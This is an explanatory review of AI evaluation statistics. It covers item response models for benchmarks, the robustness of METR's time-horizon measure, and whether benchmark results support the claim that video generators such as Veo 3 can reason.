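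Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable estimates of item properties, and even unreliable rankings, when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in their simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. The standard package mirt failed with 2,000 and 5,000 items, and py-irt, which is built for larger datasets, recovered item discrimination poorly.

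Jiang and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to check the number of models and run diagnostics before relying on a fit. If N models each attempt an item once with a chance p of passing, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is at least 1 / √(N × p × (1 − p)). The table gives this minimum for datasets of different sizes.

| Models or agents | Example | Each passes half the time | Each passes 90% of the time |
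|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PSN-IRT | 0.58 logits | 0.96 logits |
| 134 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1,348 | BIG-Bench Hard, in the first section | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With 12 models, the 95% interval for an item's difficulty is more than two logits wide even in the best case. A system whose ability equals the estimated difficulty could pass the item anywhere from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the time, depending on where in the interval the true difficulty lies. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the models' abilities as known.

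Sun and colleagues also used only 12 models, but each attempted every item several times. Eight attempts per model reduce the best-case standard error from 0.58 to 0.20 logits. However, the extra attempts only make the results for those 12 models more precise. If an item suits some models more than others, with a typical variation of one logit, the choice of 12 models adds an error of about 0.29 logits that more attempts cannot remove. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* also cautions that repeated queries are only approximately independent.

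Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty because it depends on how success changes with ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which fits item response models to a set of proof tasks, calls these estimates especially fragile when items outnumber models. Estimation is even harder when the models' abilities are clustered. Suppose eight models have an ability of 2, four have −2, and an item separates the groups perfectly. A steep curve centred at −1 fits those results almost as well as one centred at 1, because no model lies between the groups.

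For small sets of models, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends using a statistical prior, which Sun and colleagues also used to restrain extreme estimates. It also recommends splitting the data in half, fitting each half separately and comparing the results. The paper itself chooses items using one group of models and tests the choice on another. For claims about items, the split should be between models, because two halves that contain the same 12 models also share those models' peculiarities.

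### Saturation and item quality

PSN-IRT comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, who applied it to 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. It adds a fourth item property to difficulty, discrimination and guessing:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here d is the item's feasibility, the success rate that even an extremely able model cannot exceed. A question with ambiguous wording or a partly wrong answer key might have a d of 0.6.

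Zhou and colleagues found widespread saturation. The highest item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3. They also measured how steeply each item's curve rises at the ability of the best model, because an item whose curve is flat there can measure little further progress. By this measure, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) had the least room for progress and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) had the most. Many items in other benchmarks had unusually high guessing values, which they regard as a possible sign of contamination.

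There is little data to support conclusions about individual items. PSN-IRT estimates four properties of each item from 12 results, one per model. Eight of the models were strong and four were deliberately weak, which is the kind of small, clustered set that Jiang and colleagues warn about. Zhou and colleagues refitted the method on random subsets of items, and the new estimates correlated between 0.74 and 0.95 with the original ones. But each refit used the same 12 models, so this does not show whether different models would give similar values.

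Difficulty and feasibility are especially hard to tell apart. If strong models with an ability of 3 pass an item half the time and weak models almost never pass it, the item could have a difficulty of 3 and no ceiling, or a difficulty of 1, a steep curve and a ceiling of about 50%. Only results from a model stronger than any in the data could distinguish the two explanations.

The benchmark rankings are consistent with this problem. TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond have the highest average difficulty and the lowest average feasibility, while ARC-C and HellaSwag are at the opposite end of both rankings. Across all 11 benchmarks, the rank correlation between difficulty and feasibility is −0.95. Zhou and colleagues interpret low feasibility as a sign of flawed questions, but some of those questions may simply be too hard for the models they tested. If so, the scale also understates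 the difficulty of the hardest items.

The evidence is stronger for predicting results. PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80.0% of the passes and failures left out of its training, compared with 70.7% to 72.1% for four older estimation methods. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) later extended the method to estimate the uncertainty of each ability and item property. Evaluators can use these estimates to avoid choosing items that appear informative only because their properties are imprecisely estimated.

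### Choosing a small set of tasks

Evaluators often fit item response models so they can test a new system on fewer items. Zhou and colleagues chose the 1,000 items that were most informative about the abilities of the models they tested, then compared the resulting ranking with human preferences. For strong models, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.238 with all 41,871 items to 0.905 with the selected items. These values correspond to seven models, with 13 of the 21 pairs in the order people preferred before the selection and 20 after it. When the comparison included weak models, τ rose only from 0.644 to 0.689, which corresponds to one more of the 45 pairs in the preferred order.

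Items selected by discrimination alone separated strong models from weak ones so sharply that the strong models' scores no longer differed. High discrimination helps only if the item's curve is steep near the abilities the evaluator wants to compare.

An evaluator can also choose tasks one at a time, each time picking the most informative one given the results so far. Ge and colleagues tried this with 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the ability predicted by adding the contributions of the agent's model and scaffold. The average error was 0.79 logits before any tasks were run, and random selection took about 10 tasks to match that. After about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

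Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, warn that choosing purely by information tends to select very hard tasks that resemble each other. Such a set may rank agents well, but it omits the easier tasks that make up much of the full score. Their method, PTA-IRT, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes past agents' work on each task, including what they examined and which changes they made.
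2. The method fits a four-parameter model that uses these summaries as well as passes and failures.
3. It groups the tasks by how often past agents passed them, gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to its size, and picks the most informative tasks within each group.
4. The new agent attempts only the chosen tasks, and its estimated ability is used to predict its score on the whole benchmark.

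Duan and colleagues tested the method on four versions of SWE-bench, using a tenth of the tasks. The table lists the average error in the predicted score, in percentage points. The last column gives a calculated upper limit on the average error from running a random tenth of the tasks and reporting the plain success rate.

| Benchmark | PTA-IRT | Most informative tasks, no grouping | Random tenth, plain average |
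|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | 4.5 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 4.3 | 19.3 | 5.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (730) | 2.9 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Full (2,294) | 4.8 | 22.8 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4.1 | 17.6 | 4.8 |

Grouping tasks by difficulty accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the average error rises from 4.1 points to 17.6, whereas leaving the work summaries out of the selection step raises it only to 5.4. Removing the grouping affects the ranking much less, lowering Kendall's τ from 0.888 to 0.825. Selecting tasks by information alone therefore mainly distorts the level of the scores.

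Duan and colleagues did not include a random sample among their comparisons, though it is a demanding one. The best of the seven earlier methods they tested had an average error of 12.6 points, far worse than an average over randomly chosen tasks should give. PTA-IRT improves on random choice for three of the benchmarks but not for SWE-bench Full, where a tenth of the benchmark is already 229 tasks and past results came from only 14 models. An evaluator who can run a few hundred tasks may be better off drawing them at random within each band of difficulty. This keeps easy and hard tasks in their original proportions and requires only a rough estimate of how hard each task is.

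## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

The item response models in the previous section estimate difficulty from the results of AI systems. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It combines these times with a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model is expected to complete with a given chance of success. When METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure is the time a skilled person would need, not how long GPT-5 can work. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

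Human times, like step counts for web tasks, do not depend on which models take the test. They are also measured in a more familiar unit than logits.

### From task lengths to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. A later version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

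1. METR pays professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly relies on expert estimates.
3. Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a failure.
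4. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

Write t for a task's length, h for the model's 50% horizon and β for the slope of its curve. Then

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

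The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.5 it is a sixteenth.

In item response theory terms, the logarithm of h is the model's ability and the logarithm of t is the task's difficulty, which is taken from people's working times instead of estimated in the fit. The slope β works like discrimination, but it varies by AI model instead of by item. Two models' curves can therefore cross, so that one does better on short tasks and the other on long ones, as with models A and B in the opening example.

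The tasks form about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times. To calculate confidence intervals, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve to each sample.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

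A model can get a longer 50% horizon by failing easy tasks. METR's Alexander Barry (2026) showed this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured. Barry counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, then refitted the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9 hours. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

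The slope explains this. The original horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes imply a slope of about 0.6, while horizons of 9 hours and 2 hours imply a slope of about 0.9. The table gives the success rates that the two curves predict.

| Task length | Actual results, slope 0.6 | All tasks under 15 minutes passed, slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
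| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The fitting method picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so it heavily penalizes curves that give a high chance of success to tasks the model fails. If a curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with an even chance. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, so a few failures there are enough to rule it out. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, but it must still match the results for tasks of several hours. The two curves cross between 5 and 6 hours, and the shallower one is higher beyond that point, so its 50% horizon is longer.

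Results on very long tasks would normally keep the curve lower, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and Opus 4.6's predicted success rate at that length is still 37%. Earlier models had shorter horizons, well within the suite's range of task lengths, and the same change to their data did not reduce those horizons much.

A mistake in METR's own calculations had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

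Results on hard tasks can also distort the estimate for easy ones. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, points out that better results on tasks a model passes only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters and cannot fit both ends separately. Kwa adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If faults kept every model at 98% on even the shortest tasks, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

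### Which curve predicts new tasks best

Barry tried about ten other ways to relate success to task length. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, for example by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. Another uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis, treating failure on a task like a death. Others assume no particular formula and use the average success rate on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

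Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the omitted results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models had the smallest error on both measures. METR's standard curve, the Weibull curve and one of the formula-free methods had slightly larger errors.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected for noise |
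|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, own slope, predictions times 0.995 | 11.2 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 1.6 | 7.9 |

Most of the uncorrected figures are calculated from Barry's corrected figures and the percentage changes given with them. Using a shared slope gives a horizon close to the 9 hours obtained by counting every short task as a success. When the slope is fixed, extra passes can only lengthen a horizon, because they can't change how steep the curve is. The fixed-slope model is a Rasch model with difficulties taken from human time, so an AI model's horizon depends only on its weighted total of passes.

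The last column allows for errors in the task lengths. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates. To measure the effect, Barry added further random errors to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. The corrected horizons are all between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, but the method is very uncertain. Doubling the amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes lengthened the horizon by 150%.

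### Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. METR found that GPT-5 falls between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the others.

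If GPT-5 had an even chance on each task, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, instead of the observed two-thirds. If the difficulties of these tasks for GPT-5 follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about five logits to produce that result. GPT-5 would then succeed more than 99% of the time on a task one standard deviation easier than average, and less than 1% of the time on a task one standard deviation harder. At the slopes calculated for Opus 4.6, the difference in task length between 90 minutes and 3 hours accounts for only about 0.4 to 0.6 logits.

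Human time is therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5 can do a particular two-hour task. A developer can test this by running that task, or a very similar one, several times. The horizon describes an average over the kinds of task in METR's suite, and a different mix of two-hour tasks could change it considerably.

Over a wider range of lengths, human time predicts success much better. In the data from METR's original paper, it explains 83% of the variation in average success rate between tasks. Without the shortest set of tasks, which take people up to about a minute, the figure falls to about 51%, according to a recalculation in the discussion below shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, even if longer tasks were harder.

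The relationship between human working time and model success also differs between fields. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the work involved. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates METR-style horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems, but treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on which human times are used.

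### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's charts use a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in horizon covers the same distance. That distance represents the same gain in ability only if difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks.

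They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can rise at different rates but never fall. All 26 systems share the same spline and the same slope. A second version uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, made up of three parts:

difficulty = spline(task length) + family effect + task effect

The family and task effects allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and repeated runs of the same task to resemble each other. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, about 60% of sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so additional runs of the same task provide less new information than independent runs would.

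The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 3 minutes and 30 minutes are thus almost equally hard for AI systems, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, even though human time increases tenfold in both cases. Where the spline is flat, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the horizon, so progress through this range can look far larger than it was.

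Nguyen and Fithian compared their two versions with Barry's shared-slope curve by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the omitted results. Barry's curve predicted better than METR's original on 11 of their 12 measures, and both new versions did better on all 12. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, all three methods gave nearly the same curve.

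The second version also estimates an ability for each system, separate from its horizon. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch is short, so the straight line still fits the whole suite well enough to recover ability. Readers can therefore treat METR's chart as a chart of ability on these tasks, even where its label in minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could add other flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would not show.

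Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so none can establish that progress is exponential. For example, if tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, the range contains almost 17 doublings, and each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the average score. A comment on shash42's post gives scores of 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The change from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 can be described as a rise of nine points or a threefold increase in horizon. The threefold increase is meaningful if the human task times are right, but it does not imply that Claude Opus 4.5 is three times as capable as o3.

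### How much depends on a few tasks

The original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025. shash42 argues that so few tasks cannot support the conclusions people drew from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below the observed success rates at shorter lengths. The task topics are also public, so a company that trained its models on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems could lengthen their horizons, even unintentionally.

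METR's published intervals already reflect much of this uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original suite gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes of having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, METR reports that the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. People had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

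With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated pace of progress depends on which tasks METR chooses, and it has no fixed rule for choosing them.

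About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, along with their solutions, so developers could have trained on them. Barry recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of this drop comes from the suite's five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, all of which are public. On one, which involves training a small chat model, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On another, which involves getting a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust, it rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at other optimization tasks like these. Removing the public tasks removes all five RE-Bench tasks, so the comparison cannot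 separate the effect of prior exposure from skill at this kind of work. New private tasks of the same kind could separate the two.

Barry says METR's intervals often extend about a factor of two in each direction. For a 12-hour estimate, such an interval would run from 6 to 24 hours, which includes the private-task result and every figure in the table of curves. The criticism about the small number of tasks is therefore correct, but it applies mainly to people who rely on a horizon without its interval.

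### Errors in the human times

The intervals do not include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

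The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios between horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratios stay the same. An error factor that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the ratios. For example, if recorded lengths rise by a factor of 2.2 whenever true lengths double, measured horizons grow about 14% faster than true ones on a logarithmic scale. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would cause an error of this kind.

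METR uses only people's successful attempts because, according to Kwa, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This adds uncertainty, since a failed five-hour attempt may also be evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting such attempts lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas Barry's correction for random errors shortens the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. The professionals also lack the context of someone already working on a project, so METR compares a model's horizon with the work of a new employee or freelancer, who would take longer than an experienced colleague.

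### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By spring 2026, the suite was too easy to measure the leading models reliably. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) then tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported in June that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee predicted that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure horizons through the end of the year.

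METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results for public models. The suite now includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

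At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. This is not clearly a further acceleration, because Time Horizon 1.1 had already given doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The update also covers more open-ended work, including tasks that require judgment about research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs, none of which its staff considered useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

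Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article, however, says that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that models are weaker at judgment-heavy work than at tasks with checkable answers.

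METR's tests of individual models fit this pattern. In the June evaluation, METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, with an open-ended research task that required a written report, a test of conceptual reasoning, and a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because it performed strongly in the training contest, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

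Training may partly explain the difference. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a program can score, so models get far more practice at such tasks. METR's original tasks are all of this kind, so results on them may overstate what models can do on other work. METR had earlier found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

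Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap. At 80% success, horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurements of real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam compares the companies' data with projections rather than horizons METR measured, so part of the gap may come from the projection. METR itself expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a gap that large would not contradict its results for software.

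## Veo 3 and the claim that video generators can reason

Some puzzles for video generators, like all of METR's original tasks, have answers that a program can check. In one puzzle, the first frame shows a maze, and the prompt asks for a video in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green circle without crossing a wall. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such tasks to argue that video generators are becoming general-purpose models for vision, much as language models did for text. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets only an instruction, with no training for the task.

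The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Veo 3, mostly alongside its predecessor, Veo 2. They call a video's successive frames a "chain of frames", comparing them to the written steps of a language model's reasoning. Their evidence, from September 2025, is 18,384 videos: 744 for a broad survey of 62 tasks and 17,640 for closer measurements of seven.

### What counted as a success

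In the survey, Wiedemer and colleagues generated 12 videos for each task and judged the results themselves. They take any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 has the ability, and a rate close to 100% as a sign that it is reliable. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos, but it popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. Its success rates average about 83% over the ten perception tasks with a definite answer and 44% over the 15 reasoning tasks.

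These rates depend on what counts as solving the task. One prompt asks for a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium. The person got it out with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

The survey is also weak evidence of breadth. Veo 3 succeeded only once in 12 attempts on each of five tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. Its success rate is above zero on all 62 scored tasks partly because the researchers left out the tasks it failed. A separate list covers more than a dozen of these, including tying a knot, completing a jigsaw and folding a T-shirt.

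The other seven tasks used larger sets of images and, in most cases, automatic scoring. The table gives Veo 3's best result in ten attempts on four of these tasks.

| Task | Images | Veo 3, best of ten | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the edges in a photograph | 50 | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for a specialized model |
| Marking out separate objects | 50, each with one to three large objects | 0.74 out of 1 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
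| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 54, with one to nine animals | 93% | 69% for random guessing |
| Solving a 5×5 maze | 50 | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, but fell behind on 9×9 mazes. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones that the researchers drew by hand.

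The wording of the prompt mattered as much. In another task, Veo 3 had to complete a coloured pattern so that its right half mirrored its left. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten prompts on 25 familiar shapes and 25 random patterns. Veo 3 completed 68% of the random patterns on the first attempt with the best prompt and 4% with the worst, a difference of almost four logits. The prompt also changed which set was harder. With the best prompt, Veo 3 completed 48% of the shapes, a lower share than of the random patterns, but with another prompt it completed 32% of the shapes and 12% of the random patterns.

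Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their prompts carefully and that specialized models still do better on many tasks. They also warn that Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches Veo 3. For some tasks, such as a 4×4 Sudoku that Veo 3 completed in eight of 12 videos, they think the solution probably came from the language model. To test this, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the images for three key tasks, including the mazes and the mirrored patterns, and it could not solve them reliably. The maze solutions are therefore unlikely to have come from the rewriter, though an occasional lucky guess in a rewritten prompt could still contribute to a best-of-ten score.

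### How ten attempts change the apparent difficulty

If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

A task that the model usually fails can thus look like one it usually passes. Allowing ten attempts instead of one multiplies the odds of success by at least ten, which makes an item look at least 2.3 logits easier on the Rasch scale. The shift is larger for easier items. The extra attempts widen the gap in success rates between items at 1% and 10%, but nearly close the gap between items at 30% and 50%.

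Veo 3's pass@10 of 78% on fifty 5×5 mazes is consistent with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from about 14% to 78%. The rate would be about 14% if Veo 3 had the same chance on every maze, and 78% if it always solved 78% of the mazes and never solved the rest. For Veo 2, the same reasoning gives a range from 1.5% to 14%. Veo 3 is clearly better, since both models had ten attempts, but its lead on a first attempt could be anything from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 70 points.

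The animal pictures show how much ten attempts can raise the score expected from guessing. A model must produce the right number of animals, from one to nine. A random guess is right 11% of the time, and at least one of ten guesses is right 69% of the time. The correction from the section on τ-bench lowers Veo 3's score from 93% to about 77%. Some measurements also score the best frame in each video, and an eight-second video has 192 frames to choose from. Wiedemer and colleagues call this best-frame score a performance ceiling, because a user would not know in advance which frame to take. They also report results for the last frame.

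Pass@10 is useful when good results are easy to recognize. A program can check ten maze videos and keep a valid one, and a film editor can choose the best of ten clips. It can also support the claim that a model can do a task at all, if the floor stays close to zero even with ten attempts. It is not very informative when a robot has to act on the first video, or when a user doesn't know the answer and so can't tell which of ten videos is right.

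For such a user, the accuracy of the most common answer is a more useful measure than that of the best one. Wiedemer and colleagues used this measure for visual analogies, where the model must apply the change between two objects to a third. With three possible answers, random guessing would give a pass@10 of 98%. When the change was a reflection or a rotation, Veo 3 did worse than chance, and its most common answer became less accurate with more attempts. It tended to turn the object about the wrong axis, a consistent mistake that more attempts cannot correct.

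### Results on easy, medium and hard puzzles

*TiViBench* tests the claim on 595 puzzles of 24 kinds, including mazes, Sudokus and robot navigation, and assigns each puzzle to one of three difficulty levels. The scores by level in this table combine its results for four types of reasoning.

| Model | Attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 1 | 36% | 31% | 17% | 28% |
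| Veo 3.1 Fast (Google) | 1 | 41% | 21% | 16% | 26% |
| Wan2.2 (open weights) | 1 | 13% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| Wan2.2 | 5 | 23% | 15% | 11% | 16% |

Every model does worse on harder puzzles, so the difficulty levels reflect real differences in difficulty. The ranking of the models also changes with difficulty. Veo 3.1 Fast leads on the easy puzzles, mainly because it passed 38 of the 49 easy planning tasks, while Sora 2 passed 23. But Sora 2 leads overall because it does much better on the medium puzzles.

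Wan2.2 passes more of the hard puzzles with five attempts than of the medium ones with one. If it had the same 9% chance on every puzzle, the formula predicts that its pass@5 would be 39%, but the actual figure is 16%. Its successes must be concentrated on a minority of the puzzles, with a chance close to zero on most of the others. *TiViBench* interprets the improvement as a sign of untapped potential in open models, which is reasonable for that minority of puzzles.

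Other benchmarks show how much the result depends on the scoring criteria. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MME-CoF, a set of 59 problems in 12 categories such as geometry, counting and medical images. Each model made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated five qualities of each video from 0 to 4. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, but it scored 2.32 for visual stability and only 0.59 for following the instructions.

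An average of such qualities can hide a failure to solve the problem. An early version of the Chinese generator Kling scored 0.64 overall on MME-CoF but 0.01 for following the instructions. About three-quarters of its points came from visual stability. On ViGoR-Bench, which varies difficulty by changing the size of a puzzle's grid, Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of the process and 1.6% for correct results.

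Guo and colleagues studied Veo 3 more closely and concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, but it almost always failed on long paths with many branches. They did not vary length and branching separately, so their examples cannot show whether length or branching causes the failures.

### Every video model scores zero on Sudoku

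*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies a much stricter rule to 1,853 problems. A video passes only if it meets every requirement of its task. For a Sudoku, it must complete the grid correctly without changing any of the given numbers. Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan2.2 all scored 0% on 300 Sudokus, which included both 4×4 and 9×9 grids.

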